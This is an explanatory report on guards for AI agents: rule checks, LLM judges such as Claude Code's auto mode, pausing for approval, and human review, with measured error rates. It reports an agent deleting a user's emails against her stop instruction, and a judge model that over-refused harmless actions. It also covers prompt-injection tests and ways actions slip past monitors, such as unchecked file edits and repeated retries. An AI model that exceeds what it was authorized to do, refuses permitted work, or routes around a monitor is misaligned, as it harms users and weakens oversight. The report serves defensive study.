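POLAR uses the score of the lowest-scoring step and blocks anything below 0.80. For instance, a remedy with a confidence of 0.95 and a loss of 0.1 scores 0.855 and passes. POLAR never tests the reversal, so a high score means only that the list contains a way to undo the step.

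The team tested POLAR on τ²-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a telecom company. They tested six models in each business, with 150 attempted runs for each of the 18 combinations. POLAR raised the average task completion score, which ranges from 0 to 1, in eight combinations. For the airline, four of the six models gained between 0.11 and 0.18, but the two strongest got worse. For the shop, five of the six models got worse, one of them by 0.24.

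POLAR blocked 1,745 decisions, 52% because it found no way to undo the action and 48% because the effect would leave the system. In the shop, it often refused returns and exchanges, which customers legitimately ask for. Users may want an irreversible action, so checking whether an action can be undone can't replace checking whether it is authorized.

Even the airline gains may have little to do with the scoring. Kang and colleagues also restricted POLAR to exact reversals. The airline list has none, so POLAR refused almost every change, yet the gain was 0.087, compared with 0.080 for the full version in the same series of tests. A guard that refused most changes might have done as well. The benchmark also measured completed tasks, not prevented harm, so it can't show how many of the blocks were justified.

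### How much time the rules add

Fixed rules are fast, although the published delays cover different steps. *NOMOS* (2026), which turns written policies into exact checks, reports an average of 3 microseconds per decision over 1,801 replayed calls, counting only the decision. AgentTrust takes about 2 milliseconds inside the agent's own process, most of it for the session tracking that the tests never exercised. Aegis takes a median of 8.3 milliseconds, including the exchange with a separate local server, and 95% of its decisions arrive within 14.7 milliseconds.

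OATS spends most of its 67.6 milliseconds starting a new process for every call. Taneja and Weber estimate that classification takes less than about a millisecond. In *Agent-Sentry* (2026), all the fixed checks in an average task took under 10 milliseconds in total, while each call to a model that judges an action took 1.2 seconds.

At these speeds, a guard can check every call without the user noticing. Record-keeping may become the bigger problem, because OATS writes about 12 kilobytes per check and slows down as records accumulate. Over the first 15,000 checks recorded in one store, its throughput fell from about 67 classifications per second to under 20.

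## Using a second model as the judge

Fixed rules are not enough when the right verdict depends on the conversation. A call to refund 40 euros is fine if the customer wrote "my lamp never arrived, please refund me", but it goes beyond the request if the customer only asked where the lamp was. A guard can therefore pass the call to a second language model, the judge, which reads it alongside the customer's message and gives a verdict.

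Claude Code's auto mode is a good case to study because Anthropic has published its design and error rates, and outsiders have tested it.

### How auto mode reaches a verdict

According to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, the documentation for Claude Code, each call goes through a fixed order of checks, and the first one that applies decides. Anthropic's engineering article describes how the judge itself works. Together they give this sequence:

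1. **The user's own rules.** Claude Code compares the call with the user's rules for allowing, refusing or asking. A narrow rule, such as one allowing a particular test command, stays in force. Auto mode suspends broad ones, such as a rule allowing any Python command, because they would let the most damaging commands skip the judge.
2. **Reading and project edits.** Actions that only read data normally run without the judge. So do file edits inside the project folder, apart from some protected files. Anthropic's reasoning is that routine coding shouldn't have to wait, and that users can review such edits through version control.
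3. **The fast filter.** Nearly everything else goes to the judge, including shell commands and web requests. It first gives a bare yes or no, under instructions to block when in doubt.
4. **Slower reasoning.** If the filter flags the call, the judge reads the same material again and reasons step by step before deciding. Only the last instruction differs, so the second pass can reuse most of the work already done on the first.

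The agent receives the reason for a block. If the judge returns no verdict, Claude Code blocks the action, which is stricter than its default for a hook that fails.

The judge follows a long set of instructions. Some require it to evaluate what a command really does, so if the agent writes a script and then runs it, the judge has to evaluate the script's contents. Others list more than twenty kinds of action to block, and a company can add its own. The rules on consent are deliberately strict. The judge treats anything the agent chose by itself as unauthorized until the user says otherwise, and it treats "can we fix this?" as a question rather than an instruction.

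Helper agents need extra checks because the main agent writes their tasks. In a helper's session, the task takes the place of the user's message, so everything in it would look authorized. The judge therefore reviews the task before the helper starts. It reviews the helper's actions again at the end, in case planted text redirected the helper, but this last check only adds a warning to the helper's report.

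### What Anthropic hides from the judge

The judge sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations because the agent could otherwise talk the judge into a bad decision, for instance by writing that a file "is definitely agent-owned". It also removes tool results, since most hostile text arrives in them. The judge can often judge an action without them. For example, if a file tells the agent to send passwords to an outside address and the agent tries to, the judge can see from the user's messages that this goes beyond the request.

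The drawback is that the judge can't trace where a detail came from. If a user asks to cancel a job and the agent cancels "job abc123", the judge can't determine whether the agent looked up the ID or invented it. In the shop, the judge would see a refund on an order but not the lookup that showed whose order it was.

Anthropic also tested the judge with other combinations of inputs. Adding the agent's explanations and the tool results made the judge do worse on a set of real overeager actions, perhaps because a longer text can include more of the agent's own framing. A judge that saw only the tool calls missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things that users had clearly asked for.

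Anthropic has since given the judge more information, which the harness collects. The judge now receives the project's standing instructions. It is also told whether a code repository is public before the agent sends anything there. Before the agent runs a command that would discard unsaved changes, Claude Code checks whether any exist and passes the result to the judge.

This judge never reads the agent's reasoning, so it doesn't depend on that reasoning being honest. That may become more useful, since the UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that several of the properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening.

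### The first error rates

Anthropic published its first measurements in March 2026. It ran the pipeline on calls from its employees' sessions, on real overeager actions that an employee had refused or somebody had flagged afterwards, and on synthetic attempts to leak data.

| Test set | Kind of error | Fast filter alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls | Harmless calls stopped | 8.5% | 0.4% |
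| 52 real overeager actions | Dangerous actions missed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic data leaks | Dangerous actions missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage sees only the calls that the filter flagged, so it can release some of those but can't catch any that the filter missed. This reduces false alarms but increases misses. By these figures, the slower reasoning releases about 95% of the harmless calls that the filter flagged and about 11% of the overeager ones. The trade is useful, although misses on real overeager actions more than double.

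The 17% that Anthropic calls "the honest number" is imprecise because it is based on only 52 actions. Its 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 9% to 30%.

### Why most stops are wrong

A judge with a false-positive rate of 0.4% can still raise many false alarms, because harmless calls vastly outnumber dangerous ones. If we assume that 10 of 10,000 calls are dangerous, the judge would wrongly flag about 40 harmless calls. The true share of dangerous calls depends on the agent and the work.

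- Dangerous calls caught: 10 × 0.83 ≈ 8
- Harmless calls stopped: 9,990 × 0.004 ≈ 40
- Share of stops that are right: 8.3 / (8.3 + 40) ≈ 0.17

So roughly one stop in six is correct. With the fast filter alone, the guard would catch nine of the ten dangerous calls but also stop about 850 harmless ones, and only about one stop in 90 would be correct. The proportion also depends on how common dangerous calls are. If 100 of the 10,000 calls were dangerous, about two stops in three would be correct with the same judge.

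A guard model can be useful even when five out of six of its stops are mistaken. Forty needless stops in 10,000 calls do little harm if the agent simply finds another route, and the guard prevents eight of the ten dangerous actions. The other two still run, however. Anthropic doesn't recommend auto mode as a replacement for careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure.

### Taking vague consent for permission

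In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the judge correctly identified that the command would delete something or overwrite a shared history, but wrongly treated something the user had said as consent to that particular action. In one example, the user had asked the agent to clean up a pull request (a proposed change to shared code), and the judge took this as permission for a force push, which overwrites the history on the server. In others, the judge treated the user's approval of one earlier action as permission for similar actions later.

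The same thing could happen in the shop. A customer writes "please sort this out", the agent proposes a refund, and the judge takes the message as approval, even though the customer may have wanted a new lamp instead.

Anthropic tried to fix this by rewording the judge's instructions but found no version whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks. Even so, the current documentation requires the user to name both the action and the detail that makes it dangerous to clear a blocked action, so "you can force-push" isn't enough without the name of the branch. The approval covers one action unless the user makes it a standing approval.

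If the user says "don't push", the judge blocks pushes until the user lifts the ban. But the judge finds the ban by rereading the conversation at each check, so the ban can be lost if the harness shortens a long conversation and drops that message. Anthropic recommends a fixed rule for anything that must hold without exception.

### The Apollo and Trajectory Labs tests

Anthropic later brought in two outside companies and published their results in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026).

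Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, spent two weeks inserting synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. It shared the successful ones with Anthropic, which improved the judge mainly by giving it more context. Apollo then tested the new version on attacks that Anthropic had never had access to. The judge caught about half of those it had previously missed and missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. Across both sets, its miss rate fell from 12% to 7%, but that figure includes the attacks Anthropic had worked on, so the result on the unseen attacks is better evidence of real improvement. The article gives no new false-positive rate, and a stricter judge may also have stopped more harmless calls.

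Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test prompt injection in 72 scenarios, each run ten times. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against the Claude models in auto mode. Against GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, 5.83% succeeded even with Codex's own judge, Auto-review, turned on.

This comparison is weaker evidence about the two judges than it seems, because the models they guarded were not equally vulnerable. Without a guard, the attacks succeeded against Claude models only 0.09% of the time, so auto mode had almost nothing to stop. The attacks succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol 19.03% of the time without Auto-review, and Auto-review cut that rate by about 70%. That reduction is clearer evidence that a judge can help than auto mode's perfect score. OpenAI released a newer version of Auto-review after the test.

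Later in August, Willison (2026) relayed a security researcher's report of a successful injection attack on auto mode (*Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*).

### 128 ambiguous tasks

The worst result comes from *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026), a test that Anthropic had no part in. The test used 128 requests for four kinds of maintenance work: deleting old code branches, cancelling computing jobs, restarting services and deleting stored files. A typical request was to cancel "my stale job for ticket 4812" when another user also had a job for that ticket. An answer key listed the permitted targets for every request.

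The agent attempted 253 changes, of which 142 went beyond what the answer key permitted. Auto mode let 115 of those 142 through, or 81%. It also blocked 22 of the 111 permitted changes. The agent completed 32.8% of the tasks safely with auto mode and 29.7% with no guard, so the guard made little difference.

This is partly because 93 of the 253 changes never reached the judge. The test environment kept its lists of jobs and stored files in the project folder. When the agent couldn't find the usual command for deleting something, it edited the list instead, and auto mode lets project edits run unchecked. The agent was using the tool it had available, not trying to evade the guard, but 51 of the 115 misses happened this way. Reviewing the edits through version control would have been too late to prevent a job from being stopped.

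Of the 160 changes the judge saw, it missed 64 of the 91 dangerous ones (70%) and blocked 22 of the 69 harmless ones (32%), so the unchecked edits don't explain most of the failure.

### Rules that nobody had stated

Ji and colleagues describe their answer key as a mechanical application of the limits in each request, but a retest in November 2026 casts doubt on that. *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports results on the same tasks with newer versions of Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code, a coding agent from the Chinese company Alibaba. The three agents proposed 143 actions that the answer key did not permit, and 132 of these broke only rules that appeared in neither the request nor any tool result. For example, the broadest requests mention "the stale jobs" without the word "my", but the key permits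 actions only on the user's own jobs.

Many of these misses are real by Anthropic's standard, though it seems harsh to fault a judge for not enforcing a rule that nobody stated. Anthropic's own examples of what auto mode should block include nearly this case, in which a user says "cancel my job" and the agent picks the job with the closest name. Auto mode should block that because the job might belong to someone else.

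In the retest, Claude Code's judge missed 13 of 24 such actions (54%), Codex's missed 78 of 84 (93%) and Qwen Code's missed 28 of 35 (80%). These figures include only actions that reached a judge, so the 54% should be compared with the earlier 70%, not the 81%. Claude Code's result also varied between rounds, as its judge missed 10 and 16 of the same 24 actions in two further rounds. The judges blocked between 10% and 37% of permitted actions, and there was no statistically significant evidence that any of the three blocked dangerous actions more often than harmless ones.

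Replacing the judge with a stronger model from the same company didn't help. With Claude Opus 5.5 as the judge, Claude Code missed only one of the 24, but only because the model refused to carry out the second stage and Claude Code treats a refusal as a block. False blocks on a separate set of 224 harmless actions rose from 23 to 134.

Stating the limits did help. Yang and colleagues added a sentence to each request naming the permitted environment, owner and component, then resubmitted the same actions.

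| Product | Dangerous actions missed, before and after | Harmless actions blocked, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% → 8% | 42% → 2% |
| Codex | 92% → 20–26% | 10% → 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% → 20% | 29% → 2% |

Clear limits also made tool results, which auto mode hides from its judge, more useful. In tests that used the same procedure with nine models, showing tool results without stated limits didn't reduce misses overall (58% before, 62% after). With explicit limits, tool results cut misses from 9% to 2%. The gain was largest when the agent cancelled a job by its number, where misses fell from 60% to 4%, because a bare number doesn't reveal whose job it is. These differences show how much hiding tool results can increase misses. Anthropic hides them because they may contain hostile text, which the study didn't test.

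Some errors remained even when the judge had everything it needed. Codex rates both how well the request authorizes an action and how risky the action is. In one run, it rated 30 out-of-scope actions as poorly authorized and medium-risk but still approved 16 of them, mostly on the grounds that they were small or reversible. The weighted total has the same flaw, since a low enough risk score can make up for a lack of permission.

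The researchers also had the agents repeat the tasks from the start with the limits included in the request. In 384 runs, no agent proposed an action outside those limits. This result is more hopeful for written limits than the incident described earlier, but no attacker was involved. The limits also came from the answer key, so they were always complete and correct, whereas a company would have to write its own.

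### Why the miss rates range from 0 to 81%

These tests all measure auto mode, but they count different things.

| Test | Who ran it | What counted as dangerous | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real overeager actions | Anthropic | Actions that people had refused or flagged | 17% |
| Synthetic attacks | Apollo Research, with Anthropic | Attacks inserted into real coding sessions | 12%, later 7% |
| Prompt injection | Trajectory Labs, for Anthropic | Attacks that would cause irreversible harm | 0 of 720 |
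| 128 ambiguous tasks | Ji and colleagues | Any change to a target outside the answer key | 81%, or 70% of those the judge saw |
| The same tasks, newer version | Yang and colleagues | The same, only for actions that reached the judge | 54% |

The choice of actions probably matters most. Somebody had to notice each of Anthropic's 52 actions for it to enter the test set, so the set favors actions that look wrong. In the 128 tasks, the forbidden target looks almost exactly like the permitted one. An attack that sends passwords to a stranger is easier to catch than either, since hardly any user request would justify it.

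The injection test also measures the agent and the judge together. If the agent ignores the planted instruction, the attack fails before it reaches the judge. By contrast, the count for the 128 tasks includes only the guard's verdicts on actions the agent had proposed.

None of these numbers is auto mode's general miss rate. The ambiguous tasks are the closest match for the shop in one respect, because a support agent constantly chooses between similar orders and customers, and the wrong refund looks just like the right one.

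### DreamGuard: predicting where an action leads

Auto mode judges a call mainly by whether the user authorized it. *DreamGuard* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) presents a guard that estimates where the call would lead. In the paper's example, an agent finds an internal file, moves it to a shared folder and later creates a public link to that folder. Each step looks routine, but together they publish a confidential document.

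DreamGuard handles a proposed action as follows:

1. A small language model converts the task, the action and the latest tool results into lists of numbers.
2. A second, much smaller network keeps a running summary of the session, also as numbers. Its size is fixed, so a long session doesn't slow the guard down.
3. The network predicts what the summary would be after the action.
4. From this prediction it calculates an immediate hazard score h and a score for risk that is building up. It averages the second score over the whole session, with more weight on recent steps (a), and over a short recent window (r).
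5. It combines the three in a "noisy-or", a formula that treats them as separate chances of harm.

With w₁, w₂ and w₃ as weights, the combined score is

S = 1 − (1 − w₁h)(1 − w₂a)(1 − w₃r).

DreamGuard returns BLOCK if h reaches one threshold. Otherwise, it returns HOLD if S reaches a second threshold, and PASS if it doesn't. HOLD also interrupts the action, but signals weaker or accumulated evidence. The formula for S addresses a weakness of taking the maximum, because several mild warnings can add up to a HOLD. With all weights at 1 and all three scores at 0.3, the mean and the maximum are both 0.3, but S is about 0.66.

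The researchers trained the network on sessions in which each step had a label. Steps shortly before a hazardous one counted as partly risky, with the risk rising as they got closer to it. The researchers then set both thresholds on harmless sessions to limit false alarms.

DreamGuard takes about 25 milliseconds per call, far less than a judge that reasons in words. It was trained on sessions from the SafetyDrift benchmark. On other sessions from that benchmark, it caught 96.3% of the dangerous ones and raised false alarms on 3.7% of the harmless ones. These percentages match 26 of 27 and 1 of 27, so the test set was probably small. On three benchmarks it hadn't trained on, it caught between 74% and 77% of dangerous sessions, and its false alarm rate ranged from 9.8% to 29.4%. The highest rate was on AgentDojo, a widely used test of prompt injection. In a live trial with an agent based on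 GPT-5.1, the safety rate was 72.92%, and the agent kept 90.38% of its usefulness on harmless tasks.

These rates apply to whole sessions, whereas Anthropic's 0.4% applies to single calls. At 0.4% per call, a session with 50 independent harmless calls would have an 18% chance of at least one false stop, so DreamGuard's 3.7% isn't necessarily worse. The drop on unfamiliar benchmarks is the bigger concern. A company would probably have to adjust the thresholds using its own agent's sessions, as Lin and colleagues suggest. DreamGuard also processes tool results, so it can track a file across steps, but this exposes it to planted text that auto mode's judge never receives.

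### Google's rules in plain language

Google's semantic governance policies let a company write the judge's rules as ordinary sentences. According to Google Cloud's *Semantic governance overview*, a gateway intercepts the model's response before it reaches the agent's program. The gateway sends each proposed call to the judge, a language model, along with the user's request, the chat history and the company's rules. The judge checks whether the call matches what the user asked for and whether it follows the rules. If either check fails, the gateway removes the call and returns a reason. The only verdicts are allow and deny, with no equivalent of DreamGuard's hold.

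In one of Google's examples, a rule forbids automatic refunds above $75, a customer asks for a refund on an $89 order, and the judge denies the call. A fixed rule would do this job better, and the language model is more useful for rules that are hard to put into code. *Google Adds a Safety Check That Reads Every AI Agent Action* (Faisal, 2026) reports another of Google's examples, in which a finance agent may not share quarterly results outside the company before their release. The judge lets the agent email the results to the company's controller at an employee's request, but denies an email to an investor, also requested by an employee, because the company's rule takes precedence. When hidden text in a document tells the agent to delete draft forecasts, the deletion fails the first check because nobody requested it.

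Faisal dates the feature's preview to November 20, 2026. Because a language model gives the verdicts, they can vary, and Google advises companies to start with a trial mode that logs what it would have denied without blocking anything. The judge doesn't check streamed responses, which arrive piece by piece as in many chat products, so Google Cloud's *Configure semantic governance policies* requires the agent to call its model without streaming. Google plans to test the feature on AgentDojo, but for now a company would have to measure the error rates itself by running the trial mode on its own agent's calls.

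## How blocking differs from pausing

Blocking rejects a tool call and lets the agent carry on with the task, while pausing stops the run, or one branch of it, until someone or something decides whether to allow the call. Suppose the shop's support agent proposes a refund of 4,000 euros for the 40-euro lamp. If the guard blocks the call, the agent receives a refusal and can try again with 40 euros. If the guard pauses it instead, the customer waits while a supervisor reviews the proposed refund.

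| | Block | Pause |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The guard, at once | A person or another check, later |
| What the agent is told | That the call was refused, usually with a reason | Usually nothing until the decision; in some designs, that the call is waiting |
| What the system must store | Only the refusal, in the conversation | The call, its inputs and the state of the run |
| What a false alarm costs | A retry, or an unfinished task if there is no other way | The reviewer's time and a delay |
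| What happens if nobody answers | Nothing, since no answer is needed | The call waits until a time limit, if there is one |

Blocking means different things in different products. In an add-on for Strands Agents, a toolkit for building agents, "deny" raises an error and stops execution, while "steer" returns guidance and asks the model to try again. In the demonstration, an agent drafts a bank email containing a full account number, is told to mask all but the last four digits, and corrects the draft. A company that wants its agent to continue after a refusal should check whether a product's block stops execution or lets the agent try again.

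### Refusing with a reason

When Claude Code's auto mode blocks a tool call, the agent receives the refusal as the result of that call. According to Anthropic, the refusal includes an instruction to look for a safer approach and not to work around the block. A false alarm therefore usually leads to one retry instead of ending the session.

The agent can't retry forever. After three refusals in a row, or 20 in one session, Claude Code stops the model and asks the user. If it is running without a user interface, it ends the process.

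Some limit on retries is necessary because each one gives the judge another chance to miss a dangerous action. If the judge misses 17% of dangerous actions, as in Anthropic's first test, and its mistakes are independent, an agent that keeps trying dangerous actions has about a 43% chance (1 − 0.83³) of getting one through before the third refusal. The real figure could be lower, since a judge will often give the same verdict on the same action. It could also be higher if the agent learns which wording to avoid from the reasons given for each refusal.

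### Does feedback lead to a safe alternative?

The evidence is mixed. *OSGuard* (Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan, 2026) uses 45 desktop tasks in which the request is harmless but the agent could damage something on the computer. In one, the user asks the agent to clear the YouTube history, but the browser's other history should be kept. The agent, based on Claude Sonnet 4.5, could complete the original version of every task. A second model, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, checked each action and explained any block. The agent then had two retries before the run ended.

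| Outcome | No guard | Guard with feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Completed safely | 62.2% | 62.2% |
| Completed, but with damage | 37.8% | 33.3% |
| Ended after the retries | – | 4.4% |

These differences amount to two or three runs in a set of 45 tasks. The guard made one unsafe run safe, halted another unsafe run, and halted a run that had been safe without it. Most of the unsafe runs stayed unsafe, probably because the guard missed unsafe actions and so gave the agent no feedback on them. The guard model correctly classified only half of the actions taken from such tasks, compared with 80% over the whole action benchmark.

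In *From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) got much better results by training a guard model to give feedback. Their guard, Tri-Guard, answers each proposed action with "proceed", "update" or "refuse". An update blocks the action and explains why. The agent then revises its plan and the guard checks it again, up to three times. A refusal ends the task. They trained Tri-Guard on recorded agent runs annotated by GPT-5.4. When planted instructions had hijacked an ordinary task, the correct answer was "update", because the user's own request was still legitimate.

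The team tested four agents on ordinary tasks with an attacker's instructions inserted into either the user's request or a tool result. The averages below include both cases.

| Guard | Attacks that succeeded | User tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74.5% | 28.5% |
| The same model before training | 5.5% | 26.4% |
| Tri-Guard | 10.4% | 68.6% |

The untrained model stopped more attacks, but mostly by making the agent give up on the task. Training raised the share of attacks that got through by about five percentage points and raised task completion by 42 points. Revisions rarely went on for long. Of 1,885 updates, 93.4% led to a "proceed" or "refuse" in the next round, and only 2.5% reached the limit.

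The benefit is smaller than average for the strongest agent, GPT-5.1. Under the more realistic of the two attacks, which plants text in tool results, GPT-5.1 completed 70.4% of its tasks without a guard and 72.8% with Tri-Guard. Tri-Guard also cut successful attacks from 27.4% to 11.4%. For such an agent, feedback mainly lets the guard stop attacks without making the agent less useful.

The two studies also pose different problems. A planted instruction is separate from the user's task, so the guard can simply tell the agent to ignore it. In OSGuard, the danger comes from how the agent carries out a legitimate request, so a useful explanation has to identify what the agent should leave alone.

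### Saving and resuming a paused run

The OpenAI Agents SDK, a programming kit that includes a harness, shows what a pause involves. OpenAI's *Human-in-the-loop* describes the procedure, which would work like this in the shop:

1. **Mark the tool.** The developer marks the refund tool as needing approval, either always or only when a function says so, for instance for refunds above 100 euros.
2. **Interrupt.** When the model calls the tool, the SDK records a pending approval instead of running the call. At the end of that turn, the run stops and returns a list of everything that is waiting.
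3. **Save the state.** The shop's program can write the state of the run to a database and shut down. The state includes earlier approvals, unfinished work and the program's own data, so developers should keep passwords out of it.
4. **Decide.** The program shows a supervisor the tool's name and inputs. The supervisor approves or rejects, and the program can attach a message to a rejection.
5. **Resume.** The program passes the saved state back to the SDK, which continues from the point of interruption. If some calls are still undecided, the others can go ahead and the run pauses again.

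After a rejection, the agent is in the same position as after a block.

Pausing one call, such as a doubtful refund, doesn't have to stop the whole run. *Agent-First Tool API* (2026) describes a design in which the system saves the held call and tells the agent that approval is pending. The agent can then work on other tasks or inform the customer, and a later message resumes the suspended part. Until then, the agent must avoid work that depends on the missing decision.

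A check that runs at the same time as the agent does not pause it. The SDK also has checks on the user's first message, which by default start alongside the model, according to OpenAI's *Guardrails*. This saves time, but the agent may already have run tools when the check fails. If the check takes two seconds and the agent issues a refund after one, the check stops the run too late to prevent the refund. Developers can instead make the model wait until the check has finished. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* recommends this where starting the agent would be too costly or risky, and advises putting validation next to the tool that causes the effect.

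### The OpenClaw case

A pause works only if something other than the model enforces it. In February 2026, Summer Yue, who works on AI safety at Meta, was sorting her email with OpenClaw, an agent program that people run on their own computers. She asked it to suggest what to archive or delete and told it "don't action until I tell you to", but it began deleting emails without asking (Windows Central, *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*).

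Goldman (2026), in *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great*, reported for Fortune on the day of Yue's post that she couldn't stop the agent from her phone and had to run to the Mac mini hosting it. IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'* quotes her telling the agent that it hadn't stopped "until I killed all the processes on the host". Goldman writes that the agent deleted Yue's entire inbox, but Windows Central puts the loss at hundreds of emails.

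Yue said her real inbox was so large that the harness shortened the conversation and her instruction was lost. The same setup had worked for weeks on a small test inbox. The pause relied entirely on a sentence in the conversation, so nothing prevented a deletion once that sentence was gone. The agent later told her it had written the rule into its memory, but that rule is also just text that the model has to read and follow.

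*Ensuring proper AI security controls* (Lambert, 2026) describes a pause that doesn't depend on the model. Lambert built a personal assistant that treats every tool as able to change data unless the tool is marked read-only. When the model calls a tool that can change data, the harness queues the call and shows a confirmation box. The model can't run the call itself, even if it forgets its instructions. Lambert believes such a control would have stopped Yue's agent. This seems right as long as every deletion goes through the harness, but an agent with shell access might reach the mailbox another way.

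Yue also needed a working stop button, which is a separate control. *Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) tested six frameworks for building agents. In all six, at least one way of cancelling a run let a tool call already underway finish. The damage is usually limited to that one call, but one call may be enough to empty a mailbox.

### What runs during the pause

Even an enforced pause may not stop every action. Five of Khan's six frameworks, including the OpenAI Agents SDK and LangGraph, can hold an action for approval before it runs. In all five, another action in the same step took effect while the run was supposed to be paused, because the frameworks run the actions in a step in parallel and a pending approval suspends only its own branch.

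Suppose the support agent requests a refund and, in the same turn, an email telling the customer that the money is on its way. Only the refund tool needs approval. The refund is paused until a supervisor reviews it, but the email is sent and can't be recalled if the supervisor rejects the refund.

Khan ran 1,000 randomly generated workflows in LangGraph to find out which actions a pause fails to stop. All 577 effects that shared a step with the approval happened during the pause, while none of the 694 scheduled for later did. A supervisor couldn't prevent the effects in the shared step by deciding faster, because they finish before the framework reports the pause.

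How often this matters depends on the model. In ten tasks that Khan wrote to test this, GPT-4o put the sensitive call in the same turn as another call 14% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so 4% of the time, but the other calls were harmless lookups. On more natural customer-service tasks, the models made their changes one at a time. Harm from this gap is therefore probably uncommon, but a developer can avoid relying on the model to separate its changes by requiring approval for the email as well, or by having the harness run changes one after another.

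Resuming after a pause can also cause problems. LangGraph restarts the interrupted step from its beginning, so any effect that preceded the approval request in that step happens twice. Its documentation mentions this, and developers can avoid it by requesting approval at the start of the step. The OpenAI SDK keeps completed work and didn't repeat it in Khan's test.

*Resume Means Resume* (2026) describes a different error in a test with a live model. A tool correctly ran once after an approval. When the researchers resumed the run a second time with a changed decision, the tool ran again with the old value. In the shop, a supervisor who tried to correct an approved refund from 40 to 30 euros could send 40 euros twice.

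### Approvals that go out of date

The facts behind a tool call can change while it is paused for approval. Suppose a supervisor approves a refund at noon for a lamp lost in transit, but the carrier had found the parcel at eleven and delivered it. The approval was reasonable given the information in the request, but the refund is now wrong.

Shraga, Eshel and Gorelik (2026), in *Approved Too Late*, measured how often approvals go out of date in five simulated systems that adjust themselves, such as a sensor network and a program that distributes computing jobs. They took approvals that were correct when given and checked them against the state of the system eight steps later. Between 3.4% and 24.7% were no longer valid, depending on the system, even though no attacker was involved.

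Their remedy gives each approval an expiry time based on how close the system is to a limit and how fast it has been changing:

δ = min(δ_max, max(m, 0) / max(v, ε)),

where m is the distance to the limit, v is the recent average change per step, and δ_max is the longest validity allowed. The small constant ε keeps an approval from lasting too long just because nothing has changed recently. Suppose the shop sends free replacement lamps only while it has at least 10 in stock. With 40 in stock and a typical change of 3 an hour, the approval would last (40 − 10) / 3 = 10 hours.

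With this rule, the share of outdated approvals fell to between 0 and 1.8%. The formula extrapolates from recent changes, so one large order could still empty the shelves within the ten hours. A "step" also meant something different in each simulation, and none of them involved a person approving tool calls, so the percentages don't show how often a supervisor's approval would expire.

Many conditions are either true or false, such as whether a parcel is missing, rather than numbers that drift toward a limit. The guard has to check them again just before the call runs. *Faramesh* (2026) treats a person's approval as one more fact about the current situation, not as direct authorization, and the guard then evaluates the action again under the same policy. If the policy allows a refund only while the parcel is missing, and the guard can look up the parcel's status, the refund fails once the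 parcel has been found, despite the approval. *BLINDSPOT* (2026), a benchmark for agents, includes a case like this, in which a user asks the agent to share a confidential file and cites an approval that has since lapsed.

A second check narrows the gap but doesn't close it, because the parcel could still arrive between the check and the payment. Lambert takes the simpler precaution of giving the user only ten minutes to confirm a call.

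### One approval, many calls

People may approve one call and unknowingly permit others, much as auto mode's judge sometimes treats an earlier approval as broader than it was. Software can avoid this by tying each decision to a specific call. In the Python version of OpenAI's *Human-in-the-loop*, an approval normally applies to one call's ID. Lambert's harness also checks that the call it runs is byte-for-byte identical to the one the user saw.

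The SDK also offers "always approve", which covers the same tool for the rest of the run and still applies after the program saves and reloads the state. A supervisor who chooses it for a 40-euro refund also approves any later refund in that run, even one for 4,000 euros. A separate fixed limit on the amount would still catch the larger refund.

Some systems let the reviewer change a call before approving it. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* cites LangChain, whose users can approve, edit or reject a call. An edited call needs to be checked again, like any call that a guard has corrected.

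### When the queue grows or nobody answers

Each pause takes up a person's time. A supervisor who spends two minutes on each refund can review 30 an hour. If 40 arrive every hour, 80 will be waiting after eight hours, and the last of them will wait another 2 hours and 40 minutes. By then, more of the approvals would be based on outdated facts. Lambert's assistant reduces interruptions by presenting up to six calls of the same kind together, but reviewers may not read each one carefully.

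The program may also change during a long wait. OpenAI recommends storing a version number with the saved run so that the developer can resume it with compatible code.

A pause also needs a rule for what happens if no one answers. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) defines a pause by its saved state, the condition for resuming and an optional time limit. The run resumes when the limit expires, so the guard must not treat the timeout as an approval. For cybersecurity work, OpenAI advises developers to fail closed when a review times out.

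Without a time limit, an agent may wait indefinitely for a person who has gone home. The system in *Research-Native by Construction* (2026) saves the conversation and working files before any open-ended wait. It also tracks whether anyone is attending to the pause, so an unattended worker can shut down instead of running up costs. In the shop, a refund request that times out should come back to the agent marked as unreviewed, so the agent doesn't tell the customer that the shop refused it.

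## Human approval: how well it works and when to stop asking

A pause prevents harm only if the person who answers it rejects the dangerous calls. In a test Anthropic published in August 2026, people rejected about one in seven dangerous calls.

### One dangerous command among routine prompts

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to answer an agent's permission prompts in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the organizers replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did not run anything dangerous. Anthropic also gave the same commands to auto mode's judge.

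The testers stopped 13.6% of the commands and the judge stopped 89%. Anthropic published five of the counts below, and the other four follow by subtraction.

| | Judge blocked | Judge allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The judge missed 116 commands, and the testers caught only 6 of those, or about 5%. If the judge's mistakes and the testers' mistakes were unrelated, the testers would have caught about 16. The commands that the judge missed were apparently harder for people to spot too. Having a person as attentive as the testers review the commands the judge let through would have raised the number caught only from 937 to 943.

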